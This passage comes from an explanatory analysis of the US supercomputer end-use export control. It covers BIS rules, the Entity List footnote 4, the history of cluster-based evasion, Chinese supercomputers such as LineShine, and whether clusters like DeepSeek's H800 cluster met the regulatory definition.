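| Applications | Presumption of denial | Presumption of denial, with the exceptions described above |
| Notices | For exports "to a certain end-user" | Same wording |

BIS extended the supercomputer control to Macau in January 2023. In October 2023 it extended the control to all of Country Group D:5, its list of countries under a US arms embargo, which includes Russia, Iran and North Korea as well as China. The October change took effect on 17 November. BIS's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), published the same day as the wider revision of the chip rules, reorganised section 744.23 and gave supercomputers their own paragraph.

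BIS dropped the word "use" but kept on the list every activity in the EAR's definition of it: operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul and refurbishing.

Later amendments mostly concerned other parts of the section. BIS corrected and clarified it in April 2024 and amended it that December. It amended the section again in January 2025 through the AI Diffusion rule, a worldwide system of controls on advanced chips (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce that rule's new requirements, which left some companies unsure whether older restrictions on Chinese subsidiaries abroad still applied. That confusion led to the May 2026 guidance.

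BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on 15 January 2026. It allows case-by-case review of applications to send Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips to China, if the exporter meets several conditions. BIS did not amend the supercomputer paragraph, and an H200 classified under 3A090 is not on the supercomputer item list. An application to send one to a Chinese supercomputer could therefore apparently get case-by-case review, even though a weaker chip under 3A991, bound for the same machine, would normally face a presumption of denial.

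### When can BIS require a licence by notice?

Under section 744.23(b), BIS can require a licence for a particular export even if the supplier has no knowledge of a covered end use. It does this by informing the supplier of an "unacceptable risk" that someone will use the item in, or divert it to, a supercomputer or another end use in the section. Lawyers call this an "is-informed" notice. Only the Deputy Assistant Secretary for Export Administration can give or order one, and BIS must follow a spoken notice with a written one within two working days. BIS can also notify everyone by amending the EAR.

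This power is much broader than the ordinary licence requirement. It covers any item under the EAR, including EAR99 goods and chips not on the supercomputer list. BIS needs to find only a risk, and the supplier's ignorance no longer matters once it receives the notice. A company that has received no notice must still follow the ordinary rule.

The power appears to have one limit. In 2022 BIS wrote that a notice applies to a specific export "to a certain end-user". That wording was still in the text in February 2025, and the January 2026 amendment did not change it. It matters for the April 2025 notice to Nvidia, which stopped sales of a product to China rather than to one buyer.

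The natural reading of "certain" end user is that BIS must identify the buyer or buyers it is worried about. BIS had broader wording available, because the same 2022 rule restated its power to warn Americans about an "activity" that could support weapons programmes, and that power does not mention a certain end user. BIS could argue that "certain" does not have to mean "named", and that a description such as "any customer in China" is specific enough. But then the phrase would hardly limit anything, since every export to China has an end user there.

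## What was it meant to add to the limits on single chips?

The limit on single chips did not restrict quantity. A Chinese company that could buy one permitted chip without a licence could buy ten thousand on the same terms and connect them. The resulting machine might do more work than a smaller one built from forbidden chips. The supercomputer control let BIS require a licence for those sales too, if the seller knew what the buyer was building.

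### Why limit both chips and clusters?

Under the 2022 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), ECCN 3A090 covered a chip only if its links to other chips carried at least 600 gigabytes a second in total and its arithmetic score, speed multiplied by bit length, was at least 4,800. Nvidia's A100 narrowly met both thresholds, with links of 600 gigabytes a second and a score of 4,992. Nvidia then made the A800 for Chinese customers, which kept the A100's arithmetic score but had links of only 400 gigabytes a second. The slower links kept the A800 out of 3A090 until BIS rewrote the entry in October 2023.

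BIS evidently had clusters in mind even when it wrote the chip limit, because link speed matters mainly when chips work together. Chips with slower links spend more time waiting for each other's results. But a buyer could make up for some waiting by using more chips.

If the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had lowered the chip limit until no useful chip was below it, the limit would have caught an enormous range of ordinary goods. ECCN 3A991.p, the entry for slower chips, starts at 8 trillion operations a second, which the processors in many phones and laptops exceed. In its 2023 revision, BIS made the entry eligible for a licence exception for consumer communication devices. An end-use control restricts such goods only when they are going into a very large machine.

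A cluster limit would not have been enough alone either, because it depends on what the seller knows. A buyer can hide a project or split it among several suppliers. Neither tactic avoids the chip limit, which applies to a single A100 whatever the buyer says.

The supercomputer control's item list includes lower categories such as 3A991 but not 3A090, which is the best evidence that BIS wrote the control to cover hardware below the chip limit. In the same rule, BIS created 3A991.p and a matching entry for computers, 4A994.l, giving the slower hardware a classification that the control covered. A chip at the bottom of 3A991.p that works on 8-bit numbers scores 64, one seventy-fifth of the 4,800 limit in 3A090. Exporters could freely send most chips between those levels to an ordinary Chinese company, but not to a supercomputer.

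Some companies complained in their comments that BIS had given them too little time to prepare. BIS replied that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile parts for future supercomputers.

Leaving the fastest chips off the list had an odd effect that BIS probably did not intend. The licence exception for replacement parts covered chips in 3A090 but not anything under the supercomputer control. Under the wording of the 2022 rule, a company with a lawfully bought supercomputer could apparently use the exception to replace a broken A100, but would have to apply for a licence to replace a broken A800.

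### Four orders under three controls

The table shows how the rules worked in late 2022, after the A800 went on sale. The buyer is a Chinese company that is not on the Entity List, except in the last row.

| Order | Chip limit | Supercomputer end use | Named end user |
|---|---|---|---|
| One A100 | Licence needed | Not on the item list | No licence |
| One A800 | No licence | Licence only if it is for a supercomputer | No licence |
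| 12,000 A800s for one hall | No licence | Licence needed if the hall qualifies and the seller knows | No licence |
| Ordinary server processors for the National Supercomputing Center in Tianjin | No licence | Licence only if they are for a supercomputer | Licence needed |

The A100 needed a licence even for a student's desktop computer, and BIS would probably have refused it. The A800 could do the same arithmetic but needed no licence for that use. A single A800 would still have needed one if it was sent as a spare part for a 150-petaflop machine.

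The supercomputer control was meant to catch orders like the one for 12,000 A800s, each of which was permitted under the chip limit. Together the chips have a peak of about 234 petaflops in FP32, so the hall counts as a supercomputer if the operator packs them tightly enough to fit in one 41,600-cubic-foot envelope. With the spacing that IFP assumed for its H20 cluster, the racks would fill about 67,500 cubic feet, and whether the hall qualified would depend on how BIS counted the arithmetic operations and drew the envelope.

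Because the Tianjin centre was on the Entity List, BIS had since 2015 required a licence for everything under the EAR that was going there, whatever its use. Even processors for the centre's payroll office needed one. An unlisted company could buy the same processors for its own payroll without a licence. But if the company was secretly buying them for the centre, a seller who knew this needed a licence, even though the order was in the company's name.

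### Footnote 4 and goods made abroad

The Entity List also had a gap. The 28 organisations that BIS singled out in October 2022 already needed licences for all "items subject to the EAR", but many foreign-made goods were not subject to the EAR. A listed institute could therefore buy a processor that the EAR did not cover from a factory in Taiwan, even if the factory depended on American equipment.

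BIS dealt with this by adding a footnote, number 4, to the 28 entries. For these organisations, the EAR now also cover foreign-made items with the same kind of link to American technology, software or plant equipment as in the supercomputer foreign direct product rule. The seller must also know that a footnote 4 organisation is involved in one of two ways:

- The organisation is a party to the transaction, for example as purchaser or end user.
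- The item will go into, or help to develop or produce, a part or piece of equipment that the organisation makes, buys or orders.

BIS explained that many supercomputer parts based on American technology are made abroad, so conventional controls would not effectively limit the American contribution to these organisations' computing. The restriction matters particularly for a chip designer such as Phytium, which may never buy a finished American chip. It still needs a factory to make its designs, and advanced factories outside China rely heavily on American tools.

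Footnote 4 applies to certain buyers, whatever the goods are for. The supercomputer rule depends instead on how the goods will be used, and it covers any buyer. A Taiwanese processor for a supercomputer at the Tianjin centre could fall under both.

Twelve of the 28 organisations covered by Footnote 4 were not among the sixteen that BIS had listed for supercomputing in 2015, 2019 and 2021. The twelve included the AI companies SenseTime, Megvii and iFlytek, the camera maker Dahua and three universities. Footnote 4 therefore also affected AI and surveillance companies that might not own a machine anywhere near 100 petaflops.

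The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) interpreted the footnote broadly when companies asked what it covered. One asked about a third party that buys a footnote 4 organisation's product and adds a foreign-made item to it, without sending the result back to that organisation. BIS said the foreign-made item still needs a licence, because adding it is part of the larger production process. On that reasoning, an unlisted computer maker that builds a server around a Phytium processor could need licences for the foreign memory chips it adds. BIS said the answer would depend on the facts if a listed organisation merely owned shares in one of the companies or profited from the deal.

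### How clusters beat the older limits

American officials had known for more than twenty years that a buyer could get around a limit on single machines by connecting smaller ones. In the 1990s, the government rated computers in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second, and required export licences for those above a threshold that varied by country. It raised the threshold repeatedly as ordinary computers became faster.

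When the government loosened these limits in 1996, it relied on a Stanford University study that concluded high-performance computers were uncontrollable because they were available worldwide and the government lacked the resources to control them. The US General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the study in *Export Controls* (1998). It found that the study lacked evidence for this conclusion and had not assessed how countries of concern could use the machines for military purposes.

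Clusters were harder to control. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) called the existing system "ineffective" because it could not stop countries from linking uncontrolled computers. The threshold for China had just risen to 28,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second), but people had already built clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available components. The report included a photograph of a cluster at a research centre in India, which was subject to the same threshold as China. A Commerce Department advisory committee had examined three alternatives to MTOPS, but GAO said none would have solved the problem.

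A cluster with twice the theoretical speed of a commercial supercomputer was not necessarily twice as useful to a weapons designer. The U.S. House Select Committee (1999), which investigated China's acquisition of American military technology, noted that nobody had yet shown how much time and resources it would take to adapt major defence programs to linked systems and run them effectively. Officials at Los Alamos National Laboratory told GAO that the expertise to build clusters existed worldwide, including in China, but that operating one was harder than building it. Without a vendor's software, staff had to do jobs such as scheduling hundreds of separate problems by hand.

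Still, better software could remove this obstacle, and the United States was itself researching linked systems to model its nuclear stockpile. According to IT World Canada, the State Department told GAO during a later review that limiting supercomputer sales had become less effective because buyers could now cluster smaller systems.

### Adjusted Peak Performance

The government replaced MTOPS in 2006 with the double-precision measure described earlier, Adjusted Peak Performance (APP). Unlike 3A090, it adds up the performance of many processors. The 2006 rule gives the formula:

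APP = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + … + WₙRₙ

R is each processor's peak FP64 speed in teraflops, and W is its weight, which is 0.9 for a vector processor and 0.3 for any other kind. The result is in "weighted teraflops".

However, the formula applies only to certain combinations of processors. An exporter must count processors together if they share memory and are specially designed to work together, or if they work together through specially designed hardware. The exporter must not count processors together if they are connected by a local area network, the ordinary kind that links computers in a building.

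Suppose a server has two processors, each capable of 2.5 teraflops in FP64. Its APP is 0.3 × 5, or 1.5 weighted teraflops. If a manufacturer joins twenty of these servers with specially designed hardware and sells them as one computer, the APP is 30, just above the limit of 29 that applied in 2022. A customer could instead buy the same twenty servers and connect them with Ethernet. Each would still have an APP of 1.5, so none would exceed the limit. Even if the customer connected 20,000 servers this way, for a combined peak of 100 petaflops, none would exceed it. The supercomputer definition would cover those 20,000 servers if they fitted in the envelope, because BIS accepts Ethernet as a high-speed connection.

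APP measures a computer as the exporter ships it, while the supercomputer definition applies to the machine that the customer assembles. APP's one provision for later assembly covers circuit boards shipped separately if their maker specially designed them to be combined into a computer above the limit. It does not cover a complete, ordinary server just because the customer plans to connect it to thousands of others.

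The government knew about this weakness when it adopted APP. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a Congressional Research Service report from January 2006 (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), counted a cluster of easily available workstations or personal computers as a high-performance computer. But BIS wanted to concentrate on the specialised machines it thought it could still control. It had considered alternatives that included memory speed or the speed of connections between processors, but these were hard to define or required more confidential data from manufacturers. BIS expected the new limit to cut licence applications for high-performance computers by about 90 percent, or only six applications in six months.

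In 2023 a commenter asked whether an exporter should apply the APP limit or the much newer limit in 3A090. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) replied that 3A090 and 4A090 depend on the performance of a single chip, while APP describes combined performance across several. A computer could exceed both limits, so BIS added a paragraph to the APP entry for computers that also meet the limit in 4A090.

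Neither measure would have stopped the 12,000 A800s if they arrived in ordinary servers, each below the APP limit. The supercomputer control could have stopped them, but only if the seller knew enough about the hall. BIS had one advantage in controlling clusters in 2022 that it lacked in 2000, when a cluster could be built from personal computers sold in almost any shop. A large AI cluster in 2022 needed thousands of specialised chips from a few designers, chiefly Nvidia. A cluster of ordinary server processors was still harder to spot than one built from AI chips.

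### How much was it meant to catch?

Officials said at a media briefing that they intended to restrict only China's most advanced systems, which could threaten US national security, and not commercial activity, according to Gulf News' *What's a supercomputer?*, an article based on Reuters interviews.

Analysts immediately questioned whether the wording was that narrow. Wayne Lam of the research firm CCS Insight said data centres such as those of Alibaba or ByteDance could reach the petaflop threshold, and that companies might run into the limits within a couple of years. An anonymous data centre expert said it might be possible to spread a machine out and connect it with fibre-optic cables. The expert said a supercomputer architect would ordinarily object to this design, but that having no alternative encourages creativity.

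The analysts were right about the wording, which has no exemption for commercial machines. BIS's argument about military-civil fusion also made one unlikely. If officials could not reliably separate civil from military buyers, they had little reason to exempt a company like Alibaba in the regulation.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) estimated that the supercomputer control would add five licence applications a year, compared with 1,600 for the chip controls, which supports the officials' account of what they intended. BIS attributed the five to section 744.23, which also contains the controls on chip factories, but it estimated those separately, at 25.

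An ordinary data centre construction programme could alone involve more than five sales a year, since servers, processors and network equipment often come from different suppliers. BIS therefore does not seem to have expected the control to apply regularly to China's large internet companies, at least at first. But a supplier could not safely rely on that expectation, because the wording of the rule required a licence if the supplier knew that Alibaba was building a hall above the threshold.

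## Did it slow the Chinese supercomputers it was aimed at?

The control probably did not slow these supercomputers much. When BIS wrote it, China already had two scientific machines more than ten times as fast as the threshold, both with Chinese-designed processors. In June 2026 a newer Chinese machine, LineShine, took first place on the Top500. One state project ran late, but it was in trouble before the rule existed.

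### The machines that were already running

One of the two was OceanLight, at the national supercomputing centre in Wuxi. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Closing the "Quantum Supremacy" Gap*, used it to simulate a quantum computer and sustained 1.2 exaflops in FP32 on 107,520 processors. Each processor, an SW26010P, can do about 14 teraflops in FP64, according to Glenn K. Lockwood's technical notes, *New Sunway*. At that rate, 107,520 processors have a theoretical FP64 peak of about 1.5 exaflops, about fifteen times the limit in the rule.

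The other was Tianhe-3 in Tianjin, which paired an Arm-based Phytium processor with an accelerator chip called the Matrix 2000+. David Kahaner, founder of the Asian Technology Information Program, described both machines at a conference in November 2021. He said OceanLight had a peak of 1.3 exaflops and a Linpack score of 1.05 exaflops, and Tianhe-3 had a peak of 1.7 and a Linpack score of 1.3, according to Data Center Dynamics' *More details slip out about China's two secret exascale supercomputers*.

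Both machines had run Linpack by March 2021, according to an unnamed source in *Why Did China Keep Its Exascale Supercomputers Quiet?*, an article in the trade publication The Next Platform. That was a month before BIS put the Wuxi centre and Phytium on the Entity List, and nineteen months before the supercomputer control.

It is less clear who manufactured the chips, because the developers have not publicly named the factory. The obvious candidates were SMIC in Shanghai and TSMC in Taiwan, and both depended on American equipment. Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese Supercomputers Break Exascale Barrier* reasoned that because the processors were homegrown, the machines did not use crucial foreign technology, but a chip designed in China can be made in a foreign factory.

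China also had an older machine that comes close to BIS's definition, Sunway TaihuLight, which last led the Top500 in 2017. It has an FP64 peak of 125 petaflops and a footprint of 605 square metres, according to *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (2026) by Jack Dongarra, a computer scientist who co-founded the Top500. That footprint is about 6,500 square feet, close to the 6,400 in BIS's example. BIS may have used TaihuLight as its model, although it has not said so. At the rack height in BIS's example, TaihuLight would take up about 42,300 cubic feet, slightly more than the definition allows. If BIS did base the definition on TaihuLight, it probably did not mean to exclude machines slightly over the size limit.

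Kahaner also reported several Chinese systems below exascale, at 100 to 500 petaflops, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Exascale Supercomputers*. These used either homegrown technology or commercial hardware from AMD, Intel and Nvidia. Because the export control restricts what suppliers may sell, it could most affect the systems that used American chips.

### What has China built since?

| Machine | Main processors | FP64 peak | Linpack score | First known |
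|---|---|---|---|---|
| OceanLight, Wuxi | SW26010P | 1.3 to 1.5 exaflops | 1.05 exaflops | 2021 |
| Tianhe-3, Tianjin | Phytium, Matrix | 1.7 exaflops | 1.3 exaflops | 2021 |
| Tianhe Xingyi | MT3000 | Not published | Not published | After the rule |
| LineShine, Shenzhen | LX2 | 2.7 exaflops | 2.2 exaflops | 2026 |

Of these four, only LineShine has appeared on the Top500. It debuted in first place, scoring more than 20 percent higher than El Capitan, which the United States uses to maintain its nuclear weapons (Top500, *LineShine Debuts at No. 1*, 2026). It was still first in November 2026, when Top500 (2026) noted that nobody had reported another big system from China.

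LineShine has about 45,000 LX2 processors and no GPUs, the chips that do most of the arithmetic in other machines of its size. An LX2 does 60.3 teraflops in FP64, more than four times as much as OceanLight's processor. It can also read its fastest memory at about 4 terabytes a second, thirteen times OceanLight's rate. Faster memory helps in simulations, where processors often wait for data. On HPCG, a benchmark closer to simulation work than Linpack is, LineShine scored 22 petaflops and El Capitan scored 17.4. Each score is around 1 percent of the machine's Linpack result.

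LineShine clearly meets BIS's definition of a supercomputer. Dongarra gives its footprint as 333 square metres, which at BIS's rack height is about 23,000 cubic feet, just over half the volume the definition allows. Four of its roughly 90 cabinets would pass the definition's 100-petaflop threshold.

Dongarra also describes what researchers have run on it. One team simulated turbulent flow along a wall over 1.5 million time steps, using FP64 where errors mattered most and FP32 to store the data. Another used 10 billion cells to model the air around a complete aircraft. Users submitted 14 projects connected to the Gordon Bell Prize, an annual award for supercomputer applications. Three became finalists for the main prize and three for a related climate prize. None of the applications Dongarra lists involves weapons, but missile designers would use much the same methods as the flow simulations.

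Much less is public about Tianhe Xingyi. Tom's Hardware's *China uses mysterious homegrown chips for new Tianhe Xingyi supercomputer* reported that The Next Platform believed the machine could reach exascale on domestic chips. However, the machine's developers had published no Linpack result.

One smaller surprise on the November 2026 list was a China Telecom cloud system with Hygon processors and accelerators from the Chinese company MetaX. Hygon chips had last entered the ranking in November 2018, according to ServerNews' *Самый скучный TOP500 за всю историю, но с небольшим китайским сюрпризом*. BIS put Hygon on the Entity List in June 2019, under the spelling "Higon".

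### Why is the evidence so thin?

China had 228 of the 500 systems on the TOP500 list in November 2019 and 40 in November 2025, according to Elektroniktidningen's *Så bluffar USA om sina superdatorer* (2025). A year later it had 18, according to Qazinform's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine tops latest TOP500 global ranking* (2026). The fall is very weak evidence of how much computing China has, because older machines drop off the list as faster ones push them down, and Chinese operators mostly stopped submitting new ones.

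Accounts differ on when Chinese operators stopped submitting results. Tom's Hardware's *China tops the list of fastest supercomputers with a CPU-only behemoth* puts it around 2021 for the fastest machines, while Reuters' *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer* (2026) puts it in 2023. Both could be right if operators withheld their best machines first and kept submitting ordinary ones for a while. There were earlier signs of secrecy. In 2019 someone provisionally submitted two Chinese results of about 260 and 315 petaflops, either of which would have ranked first, and withdrew them before publication. Dongarra has said for years that Chinese researchers told him they were not allowed to submit.

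Gordon Bell papers provide some of the missing information, because entrants have to report what they ran and how fast it went. The Next Platform pointed out that this gave China credit for its machines without Linpack results, on applications the teams chose themselves. The papers are good evidence that a machine exists, but they don't show when its builders meant to finish it or which parts they failed to buy.

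China's domestic ranking is also incomplete. LineShine topped the 2026 edition with 4.5 times the performance of the 2025 leader, according to Global Times' *China's LineShine retains top supercomputer ranking in the world* (2026). That puts the 2025 leader at about 490 petaflops, less than half of what OceanLight reportedly scored in 2021.

Dongarra was told in China that LineShine's designers had built it without government money and therefore felt free to submit it, according to World Trade Scanner's *China's LineShine Supercomputer Overtakes U.S. Rival, Signalling New Phase in Technology Race*. They also had less to fear from publicity, because the main parts were Chinese designs that Washington could not easily cut off. An operator whose machine depended on smuggled American chips would have strong reason to keep quiet, so the publicly known machines are probably the ones that export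 controls affected least.

### What delayed the Shenzhen machine?

The clearest case of delay is an exascale computer from Sugon. *China Reveals Third Exascale Prototype* (Feldman, 2018) reported that its prototype was running in 2018 and that Xinhua expected the full machine to go to centres in Shanghai and Shenzhen. The prototype used Hygon processors, which depended on a licence from AMD, as Top500's *China Spills Details on Exascale Prototypes* confirmed. In June 2019, the US added both Sugon and the joint venture behind the processors to the Entity List.

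By November 2021 the plan was for a two-exaflop machine in Shenzhen in 2022. Kahaner already thought it would be late, doubting that Sugon could soon finish its reported switch to a new Hygon processor and a Hygon accelerator. Those doubts came eleven months before the supercomputer control, so the 2019 listing is a much better explanation for the delay.

It is unclear how long the delay lasted. If LineShine replaced the Sugon machine, Shenzhen got its two exaflops about four years late. But Tom's Hardware's *China May Have Unmatched Supercomputer Abilities, Third Exascale Machine Apparently Online* relayed a newspaper report that a third exascale system was already running. The article dates from 2022 or 2023, when Frontier and Fugaku held the top two places on the Top500. If that system was Sugon's, the delay may have been only about a year.

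LineShine's own hardware development began in 2023, after the rule, so its designers must have known about the new controls. But the Shenzhen centre had been on the Entity List since April 2021 and already faced a presumption of denial for American goods. According to Sun Yat-sen University's *SYSU-Led Supercomputer LineShine Tops 2026 TOP500 Global Ranking* (2026), LineShine's chief designer, Lu Yutong, also directs the Guangzhou centre. BIS had added that centre to the list in 2015. The same rule that created the supercomputer end-use control also extended the Entity List restriction, through footnote 4, to many foreign-made parts. It is hard to find a purchase for LineShine that only the end-use control blocked.

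### Did limits on chip manufacturing matter more?

The controls probably did slow Chinese supercomputers, though they seem to have made LineShine more expensive to run rather than kept China from building it. LineShine draws 42.2 megawatts during its Linpack run. It performs 52 billion calculations a second per watt, compared with El Capitan's 61 billion, so it uses about 42 percent more power to run about 21 percent faster. An older manufacturing process would help explain the lower efficiency, but so would the decision not to use GPUs.

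Nobody has publicly documented where the LX2 comes from. The Shenzhen centre calls both the processors and their high-bandwidth memory domestically developed, according to Liu in CNN's *Chinese supercomputer powered by homegrown chips tops US models in global ranking*. Tom's Hardware noted that one research firm attributes the processor to Huawei. By elimination, Tom's Hardware considered SMIC's 7-nanometre process the most likely source. The nanometre figure labels a generation of manufacturing, and smaller numbers are newer. The Standard's *Huawei's new laptop uses older China-made chip* reported that SMIC apparently could not yet make the next generation at scale in mid-2025, which the research firm TechInsights linked to American controls.

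Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation called China's use of ordinary processors a "loophole" and urged tighter controls on making and exporting them. But the LX2 is a poor example of the loophole. Dongarra's figures imply that each chip performs about 960 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a score of 7,680, well above the 4,800 limit in 3A090. An American company would need a licence to sell China a chip like this, whether or not it was called a GPU.

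If SMIC did make the LX2, the control's weak point was enforcement inside China. Even where BIS's rules cover a sale there, BIS has no practical way to stop a Chinese factory from delivering chips to a Chinese computer centre. It can only make the factory's tools harder to get, which it does through other rules.

The controls may also have sped up some of the work they were meant to slow. Dongarra said that limits on GPUs and chip-making machines led China to invest in its own designs. That is plausible, but China had been designing its own supercomputer processors for years before 2022, so the controls cannot be the only reason for that investment.

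### Signs that the end-use rule itself mattered

Any separate effect of the supercomputer control would show up among buyers that BIS had not already put on the Entity List. Data Center Dynamics counted eight national supercomputing centres in 2021, with two more under development. BIS had listed seven. Selling the others American processors for a 150-petaflop machine could have been legal in September 2022 but required a licence in November.

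If a project at one of those centres had been on schedule until October 2022, then stalled because its American supplier pulled out, that would be strong evidence that the control slowed it, particularly if similar projects below 100 petaflops went ahead with the same parts. Designers might also have responded by building machines of 90 petaflops or spreading larger ones across several halls. Since the control covers spare parts, operators of older machines with Intel or Nvidia chips might have run short of replacements.

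Published accounts of China's scientific supercomputers don't describe any slowdown caused by the control. This is fairly good evidence that it didn't slow the flagship machines, because they ran on domestic processors at centres that were already on the Entity List. It is much weaker evidence for the 100-to-500-petaflop systems. Their operators rarely publish results, and BIS does not publish individual licence decisions, so a cancelled order for one of these systems could easily have gone unnoticed.

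## Did Chinese AI training clusters meet the definition?

Several Chinese AI training clusters probably met the definition, but the best-known one, DeepSeek's, is a borderline case. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, which have a combined peak of about 137 petaflops in FP32 and about 1,000 in TF32. Under the rule, that cluster was a supercomputer only if TF32 counts as single precision. The biggest clusters of 2025 and 2026 are so far above 200 petaflops that this question matters much less, although the height of the room can still affect whether they meet the definition.

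Meeting the definition doesn't prove that anyone broke the rule, since a violation also depends on what the supplier sold and knew.

### How many chips does it take?

Nvidia made three main AI chips for Chinese customers after October 2022. The A800 is an A100 with slower links between chips, and the H800 is a cut-down version of the H100, the A100's successor. Nvidia made the H20 after BIS restricted the A800 and H800 in October 2023. The table lists each chip's peak speed in teraflops and the number of chips needed to reach 100 petaflops in FP64 or 200 petaflops in the other formats.

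| | A800 | H800 | H20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP64, ordinary units | 9.7 (10,310 chips) | about 1 (100,000) | about 1 (100,000) |
| FP64, matrix units | 19.5 (5,129) | about 1 (100,000) | about 1 (100,000) |
| FP32 | 19.5 (10,257) | 67 (2,986) | 44 (4,546) |
| TF32, without sparsity | 156 (1,283) | 495 (405) | 74 (2,703) |

The A800 speeds come from Lenovo Press, the server maker's technical publisher, and match those in Nvidia's A100 datasheet. The H800's FP32 and TF32 speeds are those of the H100. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), a paper on DeepSeek's hardware, describes the H800 as similar to the H100 but with slower links and lower FP64 speed. Lenovo Press lists the H100 at 989 teraflops in TF32, but the University of Tübingen ML Cloud, which runs H100s, notes that the speed without sparsity is half that.

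The H20 speeds in FP32 and TF32 come from IFP. An official datasheet is hard to find. In *Do we have manual/datasheet for NVIDIA H20?*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, a would-be buyer asks for one and someone suggests contacting the sales team. The FP64 figures for the H800 and H20 are commonly quoted approximations. More exact figures would hardly matter, because a chip reaches the FP64 limit first only if its FP64 speed is more than half its FP32 speed.

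The H20 is the slowest of the three chips in the 16-bit arithmetic used for AI training, but reaching 200 petaflops in FP32 takes fewer than half as many H20s as A800s. Nvidia slowed the H20's matrix units, which kept it under the 2023 chip limit, but its ordinary units are more than twice as fast as the A800's. TF32 runs on the matrix units, so counting TF32 toward the 200 petaflops cuts the number of chips needed by about 40 percent for the H20 and almost 90 percent for the other two.

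Lenovo's A800 specifications list FP32 (19.5 teraflops) and TF32 (156 teraflops) together under "Single-Precision Performance", so a distributor looking up the chip's single-precision speed there would find both figures. This shows that at least one large server maker groups the two formats together, but it doesn't settle what BIS meant.

*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* attributes the H800's lower FP64 speed to "regulatory compliance" without naming the regulation. It may be the older limit on Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), which was 29 weighted teraflops in 2022. A server with eight H100s, at 34 teraflops each on the ordinary units, would have an APP of about 82, while one with eight A800s would have about 23. Whatever the reason for it, the lower FP64 speed means that an H800 cluster can realistically meet the definition only through its single-precision speed.

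### Do the chips fit in the envelope?

IFP's layout for H20s has two rows of racks, with four eight-chip servers in each rack. The racks are 32 inches wide, 4 feet deep and 7 feet tall. There is a 3-foot aisle between the rows for hot air and a 4-foot aisle behind each row for cold air. Each rack takes up about 180 cubic feet, including its share of the aisles.

The next table uses that spacing for all three chips, assuming servers of the same size. The last column gives the volume above the same floor area, up to a 13-foot ceiling.

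| Chip and format | Racks needed | Cubic feet, to rack height | Cubic feet, to ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| A800, FP64 on matrix units | 161 | 29,000 | 53,800 |
| A800, FP32 | 321 | 57,800 | 107,300 |
| A800, TF32 | 41 | 7,400 | 13,700 |
| H800, FP32 | 94 | 16,900 | 31,400 |
| H800, TF32 | 13 | 2,300 | 4,300 |
| H20, FP32 | 143 | 25,700 | 47,800 |
| H20, TF32 | 85 | 15,300 | 28,400 |

Every H800 cluster in the table fits in the 41,600-cubic-foot envelope. The H20 clusters also fit, except that an H20 cluster built to the FP32 limit would be too large if BIS measured to a ceiling higher than about 11 feet.

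At IFP's spacing, the envelope holds 231 racks of A800s, or 7,392 chips, with a combined FP32 speed of 144 petaflops. Adding racks would not put more computing power into any single envelope, so a cluster laid out this way could grow to any size without meeting the FP32 test. It would still meet the FP64 test if the matrix units count, because their combined FP64 peak is also 144 petaflops and the limit is 100.

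At this spacing, a cluster can qualify on FP32 performance only if each chip delivers at least 27 teraflops, however large the cluster is. If the volume is measured up to a 13-foot ceiling, each chip needs about 50 teraflops.

These results depend heavily on how many servers the operator puts in each rack. With six to a rack, 10,257 A800s would need 214 racks and about 38,500 cubic feet, so they would fit. An operator might put only two in a rack if the building can't power or cool more, and the 4,546 H20s would then take up 285 racks and 51,300 cubic feet, which is too large to fit. IFP called its own figure a rough estimate and noted that the number of servers per rack could be lower in practice.

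### DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s

DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives enough detail to check whether V3's training cluster met the definition. The main training run took 2.664 million chip-hours, or about 54 days on 2,048 chips.

The cluster fairly clearly meets the network and volume requirements. According to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, each server has eight InfiniBand cards to make up for the H800's slower internal links, and BIS counts InfiniBand as a high-speed connection. At eight chips per server, the cluster has 256 servers. They would fill 64 racks and take up about 11,500 cubic feet at IFP's spacing, or about 21,400 cubic feet if measured to a 13-foot ceiling.

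The FP64 test isn't close either, since 2,048 chips at about 1 teraflop each come to only 2 petaflops. This leaves single precision:

- In FP32, the chips reach 137 petaflops, about two-thirds of the limit.
- In TF32, they reach 1,013 petaflops, five times the limit.

Counting the servers' CPUs wouldn't close the FP32 gap. The CPUs would have to supply another 63 petaflops, or about 245 teraflops per server, and a pair of server CPUs typically delivers only a small fraction of that. Another 938 H800s would close the gap, bringing the total to about 3,000. The technical report describes the cluster that trained V3, which may not be all the hardware DeepSeek had at the site. If the same hall and network held about 3,000 H800s, the cluster met the definition of a supercomputer whether or not TF32 counts.

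IFP wrote in April 2025 that DeepSeek's cluster was likely in breach of the control. For the 2,048 chips that DeepSeek described, this is right only if TF32 counts. The claim also requires evidence of what the seller knew. H800s were on sale in China for about seven months in 2023, while the supercomputer control covered them, but DeepSeek did not publish its description of the cluster until December 2024. A supplier could have known about the plans earlier, but the technical report is not evidence of that.

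DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic for V3 in FP8, an 8-bit format that the definition doesn't cover. The same 2,048 chips have a peak of more than 4,000 petaflops in FP8.

### High-Flyer's 10,000 A100s

High-Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund that founded DeepSeek, built a larger cluster, Fire-Flyer 2, in 2021. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (An, Bi and colleagues, 2024) describes it as having 10,000 A100s in about 1,250 servers. BIS wrote the rule in 2022, so the original purchases could not have violated it, but the cluster is a useful example because its speed is almost exactly at the limits.

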